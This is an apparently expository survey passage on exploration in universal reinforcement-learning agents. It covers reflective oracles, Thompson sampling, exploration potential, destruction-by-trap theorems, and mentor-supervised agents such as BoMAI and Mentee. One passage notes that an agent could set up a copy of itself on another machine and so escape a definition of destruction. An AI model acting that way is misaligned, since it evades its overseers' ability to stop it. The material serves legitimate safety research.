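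It is easy to find small classes of policies that contain a best reply to any mixture of their members. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player receives 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 1 and the other receives 0. In this game, one such class consists of the policies that cooperate until a chosen step (or forever) but defect permanently once the opponent has defected. The best reply to any mixture of these policies is to cooperate up to some step and defect from then on, which is also a policy in the class. But adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last action, can put the best reply outside the class.

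### Reflective oracles

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves the problem for a class that includes all computable policies. It gives programs access to a reflective oracle, which Benya Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor had developed from ideas by Paul Christiano. A program can ask the oracle whether a given randomised program outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is above p and "no" if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

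The programs in these questions may use the oracle themselves, and the oracle avoids contradictions by answering some questions randomly. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Either answer would be wrong if the oracle always gave it. But if the oracle answers "yes" half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

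If a program may never produce an output, the oracle can assign the missing probability to either output. It therefore treats every program as a complete probability distribution, but it does not reveal which programs halt.

The environment class now contains every environment that a randomised program with this oracle can compute. It includes all computable environments and the class's own Bayesian mixtures. The oracle also breaks ties between actions. To choose between actions α and β, an agent queries the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (1 + V(α) − V(β))/2, where V is the value of taking the action and then continuing optimally. In the two-environment example, "safe" is worth 0.6 and trying is worth 0.586, so the probability for "safe" over "try" is 0.507, which is above 1/2, and the oracle must return "safe". If the two values are equal, the oracle may return either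 answer at random, and both actions are optimal.

An agent with access to the oracle can therefore compute optimal policies for environments in the class. A game that contains other agents of this kind is also an environment in the class, so every agent whose prior covers the class assigns the game positive probability, which is called having a grain of truth.

Leike and colleagues also show that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions. At stage k, it considers the first k questions, rounds the oracle's answer probabilities to multiples of 2^(−k), and runs each program for k steps to look for contradictions. If it cannot extend its answers consistently, it goes back and tries others. Each stage has finitely many options and a consistent oracle exists, so every answer converges.

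### Thompson sampling in unknown games

An agent plays an ε-best response if its gap is below ε in the environment formed by the game and the other agents. If all agents do this at once, they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium.

Now let every agent use Thompson sampling over the oracle class. Each agent's environment belongs to the class, and the agent is optimal in mean there, so the probability that its gap is ε or more goes to zero. Once this probability is below 1 per cent for each of two agents, they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium with a probability of at least 98 per cent. The agents do not have to know the game, or even that other agents exist. The result covers every computable game with finitely many players, including games that never repeat. With a limit-computable oracle, the agents themselves are limit computable. (This relies on the repaired version of the single-agent theorem, with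 a fixed tolerance for the blocks.)

The argument requires only that the agents are optimal in mean and that their policies are computable with the oracle. Bayes-optimal agents can fail to be optimal in mean, and Leike and colleagues show the consequences in the game of matching pennies. Two agents each choose a side of a coin at every step. Agent 1 receives 1 if the sides match, and agent 2 receives 1 if they differ. If agent 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails while agent 2 always chooses heads, agent 1 wins two thirds of the time and agent 2 one third. Either agent could win every time by responding to the other's pattern.

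If the agents have dogmatic priors for these two policies, each stays with its own because it receives enough reward. Both agents have a grain of truth and learn to predict their own rewards correctly, but they never approach an equilibrium.

Agents can converge to an equilibrium and still do poorly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium, but it gives each agent 1/4 instead of the 3/4 from mutual cooperation. The agents also may not learn how the others would react in situations that never arise, so their policies for those situations may be poor.

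### Known games and conditions on the prior

Bayes-optimal agents need no extra exploration if they know the game. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) proves this for computable repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees the others' actions. Such players eventually behave almost as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The 2016 paper had suggested this result but unnecessarily required the players to know that the others are Bayesian.

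Matching pennies shows why knowing the game helps. Whatever an agent believes about its opponent's next move, one of its two actions wins with probability at least 1/2, so an agent that knows the rules will not accept winning only a third of the time. If the agents give almost all weight to the next reward, they end up choosing heads and tails with nearly equal probability.

This random behaviour also explains how the class avoids older impossibility results. John Nachbar's theorems assume, among other things, that for every randomised policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that takes only actions the randomised one chooses with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a policy in the oracle class that has no such counterpart. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if random real numbers slightly change the payoffs, because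 exact ties then almost never occur and rational players have no reason to randomise. But the oracle class is countable, and changing payoffs by arbitrary real numbers leads outside it.

For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues add the condition that the prior's weights sum to 1 and that a program can approximate them to any chosen accuracy. The simplicity weights 2^(−K) sum to less than 1, which Leike and his co-authors had called unimportant. But a Thompson sampling agent has to draw an environment from its prior, and with such weights the draw can fail. Weights of 1/(k(k+1)) for the k-th program on a list would meet both requirements.

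The assumption that all agents use the same reflective oracle is harder to defend. There are many reflective oracles, and they may complete the same program differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a common oracle for independent players, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of one culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption matters less for a single agent, because the agent's guarantee also holds in environments that never use the oracle.

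### Agents that predict their own actions

In all these results, an agent treats its own choice as independent of the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents that consider themselves part of the world and predict their own actions as well as their percepts. It too uses reflective oracles to obtain a class that contains the learners themselves.

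The change can reverse an agent's decision. Suppose two identical copies play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. Defecting yields 1/4 more than cooperating whatever the other copy does, so both defect in the only Nash equilibrium. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice compares 3/4 for mutual cooperation with 1/4 for mutual defection, and cooperates.

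Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which every agent responds nearly optimally according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself. Reaching this equilibrium does not ensure the missing exploration, because AIXI also acts optimally by its own beliefs when it plays "safe" forever in environment B.

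## How do the methods compare in requirements and learning speed?

The table lists what each agent needs for its guarantee and what directs its exploration.

| Agent | Environment class | Guarantee | Horizon | Prior | What directs exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 burst agent | deterministic computable environments | weak | bounded (geometric discounting) | none, but an ordered list of environments | coin tosses |
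| BayesExp | any countable class | weak | grows more slowly than t | positive weights, finite entropy | expected information gain |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class | in mean | any, if the tolerance for blocks is fixed | positive weights | optimal policies of environments drawn from the posterior |
| Inq | any countable class | strong | bounded | positive weights, finite entropy | expected information gain |
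| Optimistic agent | finite classes of deterministic environments | strong | bounded (geometric discounting) | none | the highest value still possible |
| AIQI | any class that meets the grain-of-truth condition | strong, to within ε | bounded (geometric or steeper discounting) | positive weight on the true distribution of returns | random actions at a fixed rate |

For the optimistic agent, the table covers only the basic version.

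Under geometric discounting, Inq's guarantee implies those of BayesExp and Thompson sampling, and Inq needs little more from the prior than they do. But when the horizon grows in proportion to the time step t, Thompson sampling is still optimal in mean, while Inq can fail all three guarantees.

Since none of these guarantees limits how long an agent may take to learn, one has to compare the agents' speed on particular classes.

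### Speed in two small classes

The next table compares the agents in environments A and B, where the action "safe" always gives a reward of 0.6 and "try" gives 0 in A and 1 in B. The settings are the same as in the earlier sections, including a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior weight of 0.1 on B.

| Agent | Steps until it has tried with a probability of about 98 per cent | Reward lost if it is in A |
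|---|---|---|
| AIXI | never tries | 0 |
| 2011 burst agent | 1,000 | 29 in the first million steps |
| BayesExp | 20 at most | up to 6.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 13.8 if it first draws B at step 125 |
| Inq | 10 | about 1 |
| Optimistic agent | 1 | 0.6 |
| AIQI | 7,800 | 300 in the first million steps |

Fast exploration sacrifices little reward in this class because a single attempt reveals the environment. It can sacrifice much more when there are many possibilities to test. In an example from Leike and colleagues, the class contains 100 slot machines with equal prior weights. On every machine, the first arm pays 0.99, one of the other 100 arms pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. The machines differ only in which arm pays 1.

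With a discount factor of 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm. It would search for the good arm only if the first arm gave a reward below about 0.63. It loses 0.01 per step forever, so it narrowly fails all three guarantees.

Now suppose that a Thompson sampling agent draws a new machine after every pull. It never pulls the first arm, because that arm is not the best one on any machine. Each failure rules out one machine, so the agent is equally likely to find the good arm on its first pull, its hundredth, or any pull in between. On average it makes 49.5 failed pulls, so it loses about 50 units over the 100 steps. For n machines and a discount factor γ, its value at the start is

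(1/n) × (1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1)) = (1 − γ^n)/(n(1 − γ)),

which is 0.634 here, compared with 0.99 for the Bayes-optimal agent. Leike and colleagues print a different formula, 1/(n − γ^(n−1)), which gives only 0.010. That cannot be right for an agent that redraws after every pull, because even if it finds the good arm last, its value is 0.99^99, or 0.37.

Their own algorithm keeps each draw for an effective horizon, which is 230 steps at a tolerance of 0.1, instead of redrawing after every pull. The agent therefore stays with one arm for the first 100 steps and loses 99 units on average. Its value at the start is about 0.011.

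Searching eventually leads to a lower total loss. The Bayes-optimal agent's total loss reaches 49.5 units after 4,950 steps and keeps growing, while the agent that redraws after every pull loses nothing more once it has found the good arm. If the redrawing agent instead commits to each draw for 230 steps, it takes about 1.1 million steps for the two agents' total losses to become equal.

The other exploring agents have the same problem. The optimistic agent also tests the arms one by one and makes the same number of failed pulls on average. Inq starts to search immediately, with a probability of 0.20 at the first step. By definition, no agent has a higher expected discounted reward under the prior than the Bayes-optimal agent, so exploring more than that agent does can never increase this expected reward.

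### Grid-world experiments

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* compares several of these agents in simulated mazes. The standard maze is a 10 × 10 grid of tiles, some of which are walls. The agent starts in a corner and can move in four directions or stand still. One tile contains a dispenser, which gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step the agent spends there. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It sees only which adjacent tiles are walls, so it can recognise the dispenser only by its rewards.

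In the main comparison, the agent knows the maze and the payout probability but not where the dispenser is. The class therefore has 100 environments, one for each tile, all with equal prior weight. The agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 and plans six steps ahead by simulating 600 possible futures. The results are averages over 50 runs.

Thompson sampling earned less reward than the approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent, and its results varied widely between runs. According to *AIXIjs*, none of the 50 Thompson sampling runs found the dispenser in fewer than 50 steps. Tabular Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action, did worse with 5 per cent random exploration, and its average reward was still negative after 200 steps.

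The first explanation for Thompson sampling's poor result is that the agent keeps waiting at a tile after it has strong evidence that the tile is not the dispenser. The best policy for any environment in this class is to walk to one tile and wait there, so the agent stays until its next draw, even though four steps without a reward make it more than 99 per cent certain that the tile is wrong. The second explanation is that the agent often draws an environment whose dispenser is more than six steps away. Its planner then finds no reward, and the agent does nothing useful. A longer planning horizon would reduce the second problem but worsen the first, because the horizon is also the length of the agent's blocks.

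Thompson sampling does have the practical advantage of needing less computation. It plans with a single environment, while the Bayes-optimal agent has to simulate the whole mixture, which multiplies the worst-case computation by the number of environments. *AIXIjs* estimates that an agent that plans for information gain multiplies it by the square of that number, because it also has to calculate the entropy of the posterior at every simulated step. With 100 environments, these two agents would need 100 and 10,000 times as much computation as Thompson sampling in the worst case. The performance gap between Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal agent narrowed when both had 100 milliseconds per action and a planning horizon of ten steps.

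Cohen and colleagues compared Inq, with η = 1, to BayesExp and Thompson sampling using the same software and settings. On a 10 × 10 grid, all three performed about equally well. On a 20 × 20 grid, Thompson sampling fell behind the other two, which again performed about equally well. Cohen and colleagues think this is because the Thompson agent moves at random whenever it draws a dispenser beyond its planning horizon, whereas the other two always have a reason to visit new tiles.

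The size of the grid makes this explanation plausible. Without walls, only 28 tiles, including the corner itself, lie within six moves of a corner. They make up 28 per cent of the smaller grid and 7 per cent of the larger one. An agent that starts in a corner and draws from a uniform prior would therefore pick an unreachable dispenser 72 per cent of the time on the smaller grid and 93 per cent on the larger.

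### What the experiments test

These experiments provide little information about the theorems. The class of possible dispenser locations has 100 members on the smaller grid and would have 400 on the larger one, whereas the theorems cover infinite classes. The maze never changes, and the agent can always return to earlier positions. If the agent knows everything except the dispenser's location, it can identify its environment from the first reward. After that, Inq and BayesExp have nothing left to learn, and Thompson sampling always draws the true environment. With a perfect planner, all three would be optimal from that point, so the experiments mainly measure how soon each agent finds its first reward.

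The planner is also far from perfect. The next six steps carry only about 6 per cent of the remaining discount weight, so the agents in the experiments are much more short-sighted than those in the proofs. The 2026 experiments in *A Model-Free Universal AI* do not test AIQI's guarantee either.

The grid worlds are better for showing how particular exploration rules behave. In one test, *AIXIjs* used a richer model in which the agent does not know the maze's layout. After 200 steps, the agent that seeks information gain had visited 98.8 per cent of the reachable tiles on average, while two agents that seek unpredictable percepts had visited 86.9 and 72.7 per cent.

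In another experiment, an agent acted on the simplest hypothesis about its environment that its experience had not yet contradicted, much as the 2011 agent does between bursts. Its first hypothesis was that the dispenser was on its starting tile. A dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 can fail to do so many times in a row, so the agent's experience never strictly contradicted this hypothesis, and the agent never left the corner. When the dispenser always gave a reward, the same agent did better than the Bayes-optimal one because it searched the tiles near the start first. *AIXIjs* also reproduces the effect of a dogmatic prior. An agent that considered the adjacent tiles likely traps stayed in its corner for the whole run, although the maze contained no traps.

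In *AIXIjs*, the agents that seek unpredictable percepts earned more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, even when that agent's planner had more simulations. Aslanides, who wrote the thesis, had expected the Bayes-optimal agent's reward to be an upper bound, and found no convincing explanation. But Bayes-optimality concerns the average over all possible dispenser locations, and all runs used the same maze, so another agent can do better if its search happens to suit that maze. The two accounts disagree about the richer model. *AIXIjs* reports that the Bayes-optimal agent earns considerably less with it, while *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* reports that it performs significantly better.

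### Exploration potential

Comparing rewards does not show directly how much an agent still has to explore. Information gain does not show it either, because some information has no bearing on reward. In *Exploration Potential*, Leike proposes a measure that takes reward into account. For a Bayesian agent, the exploration potential after a history h is

EP(h) = Σ w(ν | h) × |V∗(ν, h) − V(π(ν), ξ, h)|,

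where π(ν) is the optimal policy of environment ν. Each term compares the value of this policy in ν with the mixture's estimate of its value. The exploration potential is therefore high if the agent might be in an environment whose best policy it misjudges. It always lies between 0 and 1. Since it depends on neither the true environment nor the agent's future actions, an agent that can calculate its posterior and the relevant values can monitor it.

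In the class of A and B, the mixture correctly gives "always safe" the value 0.6, so the term for A is zero. "Always try" has the value 1 in B but only 0.1 in the mixture. The exploration potential is therefore 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and it stays at that value while AIXI plays "safe". A single "try" would reduce it to zero.

Now suppose that A and B each come in two equally likely versions, which differ only in the colour of a hidden lamp. If the agent can look at the lamp, it can gain another 0.693 nats of information, which counts in favour of looking under BayesExp and Inq. The exploration potential is still 0.09, because the colour does not affect the value of any policy.

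Leike's example is a slot machine with three arms whose average rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and −1, all equally noisy. Each pull provides the same amount of information about its arm. An agent that maximises information gain therefore keeps pulling the third arm in a fixed share of its steps, even though it is easy to tell that this arm is the worst. An agent guided by exploration potential concentrates on the first two arms.

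A low exploration potential is sufficient for the Bayes-optimal policy to be nearly optimal in the true environment μ. For each ν, the Bayes-optimal policy is at least as good in the mixture as π(ν). Its average gap, weighted by the posterior, is therefore at most EP(h), and its gap in μ is at most

EP(h)/w(μ | h).

With probability 1, the posterior weight of μ does not approach zero, so the gap goes to zero if the exploration potential does. (Leike's bound also has a term for errors in the agent's estimate of its own value, but this term is unnecessary for a Bayesian agent.) The agent still has to use what it has learned. For example, an agent that forever pulls all the arms of a slot machine in turn learns everything it needs but never becomes optimal.

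Leike also proves a converse. If an agent is optimal in mean in every environment of the class, and each environment has a "strongly unique" optimal policy, then the agent's exploration potential goes to zero in probability. "Strongly unique" roughly means that no substantially different policy comes arbitrarily close to the optimal value.

The condition matters when there are ties. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action gives a reward of 0.6 in both, and a second action gives 0.6 in the first environment and 0 in the second. An agent that always takes the first action is optimal in both environments. But if the definition uses "always take the second action" as the optimal policy for the first environment, the exploration potential stays at 0.15. The claim that exploration potential is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality therefore holds only with these qualifications.

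Leike also tested an agent that always takes the action expected to reduce its exploration potential the most. The test used a slot machine whose four arms pay with probabilities 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. After 10,000 steps, the agent did better than UCB1, a standard optimistic method, but worse than Thompson sampling. Leike warns that the rule is generally a poor way to collect reward in more complex environments such as MDPs.

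Another limitation of exploration potential is that it measures how badly the agent misjudges policies that might be optimal, but not how much the agent would gain by switching to one of them. In the class of 100 slot machines, each machine's best policy has value 1 on that machine but only 0.01 in the mixture, so the exploration potential is 0.99, almost the maximum. Yet finding the good arm would add only 0.01 to the agent's reward per step.

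## Should an agent explore to the limit when some mistakes are permanent?

So far, exploration has mostly reduced the agent's reward by a limited amount. In an environment with a trap, one exploratory action can eliminate all future reward. None of the three guarantees accounts for this loss, and agents must risk it to meet them.

### Why the agent has to test the trap

Let C be the third environment from the section on AIXI, where "safe" gives reward 0.6 and the first "try" leads to reward 0 forever. In a class that contains A, B and C, every agent that meets any of the three guarantees will eventually choose "try" in C with probability 1.

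This is because B and C look identical until the first "try". If the agent had a positive probability of never trying in B, then in the runs where it never tries, its chance of ever trying would go to zero and its gap would approach 0.4, violating all three guarantees. The agent must therefore try with probability 1 in B, and so also in C. After it tries in C, every policy earns 0, so the gap is 0 and the agent counts as optimal.

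Leike and colleagues observe that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps and forces it to explore all of them, since any trap might contain "hidden treasure". Exploring slowly only delays the loss. An agent that tries with probability 1/(t ln t) at each step t from step 3 on is about as cautious as a strongly optimal agent can be here, but it still has a 94 per cent chance of being in the trap in C by step one million.

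### Destroyed or incapacitated

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* generalises this argument to the class of all computable environments. It defines an event as a set of infinite histories, and the event happens if the actual history belongs to the set. An event is "accessible infinitely often" if the agent keeps getting recognisable opportunities to cause it. More precisely, there must be

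- a situation that a program can recognise and that recurs infinitely often,
- a computable deterministic plan, and
- a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0, such that following the plan for k steps from that situation causes the event with a probability above ε.

If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that percepts no longer depend on the agent's actions. Either definition could misclassify an agent that has set up a copy of itself on another machine. An agent is "incapacitated" if its destruction becomes inaccessible. The term suits an agent acting in the physical world, which would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer do itself serious harm. It does not suit a chess program, which loses nothing by being unable to destroy itself.

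The theorems also assume "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. C satisfies this assumption because no policy there is worth more than 0.6, but B does not, because always trying has value 1. An agent that knows it will always receive the maximum reward has no reason to explore further.

Theorem 1 states that if the true environment μ satisfies this assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. For the event of the agent's destruction, this means that the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The proof has four steps:

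1. **Construct a twin.** Choose a plan, a recurring situation and a number of steps m. The twin environment behaves like μ until the agent has followed the plan for m steps from that situation n times. From then on, it pays 1 at every step. The twin is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
2. **Show that the agent takes the last step.** Suppose that the agent is infinitely often one step short of the nth completion but never takes that step. Its chance of ever taking it then goes to zero, so its value in the twin approaches its value in μ, which stays below 1. The optimal value in the twin is 1 each time, so the gap does not go to zero. This contradicts strong optimality.
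3. **Extend the argument to longer plans.** The second step shows that the agent follows the plan for one step infinitely often. It is then infinitely often one step short of completing two steps, so it completes two steps infinitely often as well, and so on up to any m.
4. **Apply this to the event.** If the event is accessible infinitely often, the agent makes infinitely many separate attempts that each cause it with a probability above ε. For ε = 0.01, the chance of avoiding the event is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000.

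The theorem does not specify when the destruction will happen. It applies equally to events a designer would welcome, because the agent tries everything. The paper states that BayesExp, the Thompson agent and Inq all try everything in this sense, even where the No Heaven assumption fails.

### How much less does weak optimality require?

Theorem 2 has a weaker conclusion for weakly optimal agents. Every event either happens or stops being "regularly" accessible, meaning that the steps at which the agent can cause it no longer make up a positive share of all steps.

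Suppose the action "safe" always gives reward 0.6 and a door opens only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In one environment the door leads to reward 0 forever, and in the other to reward 1 forever. An agent that never goes through the door has a gap of 0.4 at each opening in the second environment, but the openings are so rare that its average gap goes to zero. It therefore meets the weak guarantee in both environments and avoids the trap in the first. A strongly optimal agent has to go through the door eventually. So does an agent that is optimal in mean, because otherwise its expected gap at step 2^k would not go to zero.

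Theorem 2 also needs a qualification that the paper does not state, because it can fail when the trap lies at the end of a long path. Suppose the agent can leave "safe" at any time and walk 22 steps without reward to a trap, and can turn back at any earlier point. Even if the path led to reward 1 forever, walking it would be worth only 0.9^22, or about 0.1, so staying at "safe" would still be optimal. A weakly optimal agent can test the first five steps more and more rarely and always turn back, but a strongly optimal agent's gap has to go to zero even on the rare occasions when it is on the path. From the fifth step, a reward at the sixth would be worth having, so the strongly optimal agent must test the sixth step too, and the same reasoning applies at each later step until it reaches the trap. Theorem 2 holds for plans short enough that a maximal reward at their end would make them worthwhile.

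### When the agent can recover from mistakes

Exploration is much safer where the agent can undo its mistakes. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that switches to the optimal policy late can do almost as well from then on as one that followed it from the start. Formally, they compare the expected optimal value from step t onwards after following the optimal policy until t with the same value after following any other policy until t. In a recoverable environment, the largest possible difference between the two goes to zero as t grows.

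Their Theorem 11 states that an agent that is optimal in mean has regret that grows more slowly than time in every recoverable environment, provided that the discount function meets three conditions:

- Every weight γ(t) is positive.
- The weights never increase.
- For every ε, the horizon H(t, ε) grows more slowly than t.

Regret compares the agent with policies that acted well from the beginning, so this is a much stronger result than a vanishing gap. The proof compares the agent with an arbitrary competitor:

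1. By recoverability, the expected optimal value at a late step t is nearly the same whether the agent or the competitor produced the history.
2. By optimality in mean, the agent's own expected value is close to the expected optimal value on its history. From some step t₀ on, the competitor's expected value therefore exceeds the agent's by less than ε.
3. Let d(k) be the competitor's expected reward at step k minus the agent's. For every t ≥ t₀, the second step then says that

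   γ(t)d(t) + γ(t+1)d(t+1) + … < ε × Γ(t).

4. To remove the discounting, multiply the inequality for t₀ by 1/γ(t₀) and each later one by 1/γ(t) − 1/γ(t−1), and add them up to step m. The multipliers cannot be negative because the weights never increase. Those up to step k add up to 1/γ(k), so each d(k) between t₀ and m is left with the coefficient 1. Bounding the rewards after step m then gives

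   d(1) + … + d(m) ≤ t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H(m, ε) × (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

5. Divide by m. The first and last terms vanish as m grows, and ε can be as small as we like.

With the weights exp(−√t)/√t and ε = 0.1, the last term is about 5,600 at step one million, or less than 0.006 per step. The size of t₀ is unknown, so the theorem gives no rate.

The result can fail if any of the three conditions is dropped. If some steps have weight zero, the agent may waste all of them. If the weights oscillate, it may make mistakes that lose reward whenever the weights are low. If the horizon grows in proportion to t, the agent may repeatedly spend a fixed share of its lifetime exploring.

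### Why geometric discounting makes recovery hard

Geometric discounting satisfies all three conditions, but it makes recoverability very hard to achieve. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step at home and needs one step without reward to return from anywhere else. With a discount factor of 0.9, being away reduces the optimal value from 0.6 to 0.54. This difference of 0.06 is the same at every step t, so the environment is not recoverable even though the agent can always return in one step. With the discount weights exp(−√t)/√t, the difference is about 0.3/√t, which is 0.003 at step 10,000 and goes to zero as t grows.

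A short-sighted agent can also have high regret without making any mistake by its own standard. Suppose that home pays 0.6 per step, and that a walk of 30 steps without reward leads to a place that pays 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the walk is worth only 0.04, compared with 0.6 for staying, so the optimal policy is to stay at home. After 1,000 steps, the agent has earned 600 units instead of the possible 970. With discount weights of exp(−√t)/√t, an agent at home would set out by about step 850.

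Leike and colleagues note that a growing horizon makes every finite-state MDP recoverable if some policy leads from any state to any other, even if its states are hidden. This helps Thompson sampling most, because its guarantee in mean does not need a bounded horizon. Inq's guarantee does need one, so the regret theorem covers Inq mainly in environments where earlier actions hardly matter, such as slot machines.

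The converse of the theorem is false, because an agent can have very low regret without being optimal in mean. The player from the first section who pulls the bad arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on loses only 20 units in the first million steps, but is not optimal in mean under geometric discounting.

### Is AIXI right to stop exploring?

Given the destruction theorems, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* calls it "reasonable behavior" for AIXI to decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Its example is a class much like A and the environments Bₖ, in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other may start to give 1 at any step. With a discount factor of 0.9, one attempt at the first step is worth 0.5875, so the Bayes-optimal agent explores early on. After a failed attempt at step 100, the probability that the second action will ever give a reward is 1/103,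 and another attempt is worth at most 0.455. This example has no trap, so it shows only that exploration can stop being worth the reward given up to explore.

C is a better argument for Bayes-optimality. Even if C has a prior weight of 0.99, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually play "try", although the action's expected value under the agent's own beliefs at that time is less than 0.01. A Bayes-optimal agent weighs the danger against the possible gain.

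In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues defend the Bayesian standard in similar terms. The group is mostly at Google DeepMind and includes Hutter and Orseau. They point out that AIXI explores only where it expects the knowledge to be useful, and that no agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior. They say AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. But in the example with A and B, AIXI never explores even though it remains uncertain.

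The main objection to Bayes-optimality is that it inherits every fault of the prior. Leike and colleagues argue that a Bayesian agent does not explore enough to lose its prior's bias, and the dogmatic prior is the extreme case. Much smaller differences between priors can also determine whether an agent explores. In the three-environment example, a prior weight of 0.12 on C was just enough to keep the agent from ever exploring, whereas with a weight of 0.11 it would explore at once. The more optimistic agent loses everything if it is in C, and the more cautious one forgoes 0.4 per step forever if it is in B. Both are Bayes-optimal, so a designer cannot use Bayes-optimality to choose between them.

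Genewein and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say that the average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for a system that has to work in ours, and that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice. As a possible remedy, they suggest training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

An agent with a reliable model of its surroundings might also avoid much of the dilemma. It could limit its experiments to those whose outcome is uncertain but almost certainly harmless, as people do when they try an unfamiliar dish in a restaurant. But it would have to be confident that the laws it has learned will continue to hold. An agent that must succeed in all computable environments cannot assume this, because in some of them the laws later change.

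The destruction theorems are therefore a strong reason not to aim for asymptotic optimality in such a large class of environments when the traps are real, but they do not show that any particular prior is safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* compares the situation to raising children, where parents keep the surroundings nearly free of irreversible dangers until the children know enough to judge risks for themselves. A Bayes-optimal agent could benefit from such help too, since otherwise how it balances learning against safety depends only on its prior.

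### Letting a mentor explore

One way to provide this help is to have someone else do the exploring. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, do this with the agent BoMAI ("Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence"), which works in episodes of fixed length. In some episodes a human mentor chooses all the actions. In the others, the agent maximises its reward for that episode according to the most probable environment. The probability p of a mentor's episode is

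p = min{1, η × expected information gain},

where η is a positive constant and the gain covers both the environment and the mentor's policy.

Like Inq's exploration, the agent's reliance on the mentor declines because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, so p goes to zero with probability 1. The agent's expected reward per episode eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, to within any tolerance. The prior must meet the same conditions as for Inq, and so must the agent's beliefs about the mentor's policy.

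Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) describe this as "side-stepping the safe exploration problem" in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of the paper. The designer now has to find a mentor who can be trusted to avoid the traps.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* introduces a more far-sighted agent called Mentee. Like Inq, Mentee considers exploratory periods of every length and decides again at each step whether to explore, but the mentor chooses the actions when it explores. If the horizon is bounded, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor goes to zero, and its value becomes at least as high as the mentor's.

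The paper tests Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid world where each tile has a 20 per cent chance of being a trap, which gives a reward of −30 at every step after an agent enters it. The mentor knows where the traps are and otherwise moves at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than BayesExp, Inq, the Thompson agent and its own mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of its steps. The three agents without a mentor kept exploring until they fell into traps. The test shows that a mentor who knows all the dangers can help, but it doesn't show how well Mentee does with a fallible one.

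Mentee gives up asymptotic optimality. If its mentor always plays "safe", Mentee may do the same forever in B and remain 0.4 below the optimum. Mentee is not entirely safe either, because it takes the Bayes-optimal action when it does not defer to the mentor. With a prior weight of 0.11 on C, that action is "try", so Mentee can fall into the trap without exploring. It still meets its guarantee, because the theorem's benchmark is a mentor who takes over from the agent's own history, and in the trap the mentor would also earn 0.

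### Adding pessimism

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to make the agent's own actions safer as well. Their agent collects environments, starting with the most probable, until their total posterior probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these environments.

To decide whether to defer, the agent draws an environment and a possible policy for the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the value of that policy in that environment. It defers if this value exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the worst-case value is zero.

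Suppose that C has a weight of 0.12 and β is 0.95. A and B together cover only 88 per cent, so the agent has to consider C too. In the worst case, trying is worth 0 and "safe" is worth 0.6, so the agent plays "safe" when it acts on its own. (The theory requires real rewards to stay above some positive number, so zero here stands for a tiny reward.) Suppose also that the agent gives equal probability to a mentor who always plays "safe" and one who always tries, and that the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2. It then defers only if it draws B, draws the mentor who tries and gets a random amount below 0.4. This has a probability of 0.264 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 2.6 per cent per step, so the agent defers after about 38 steps on average. If the mentor plays "safe", the agent has learned the mentor's policy and never defers again. If the mentor tries and the environment is B, the agent can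 earn 1 at every later step.

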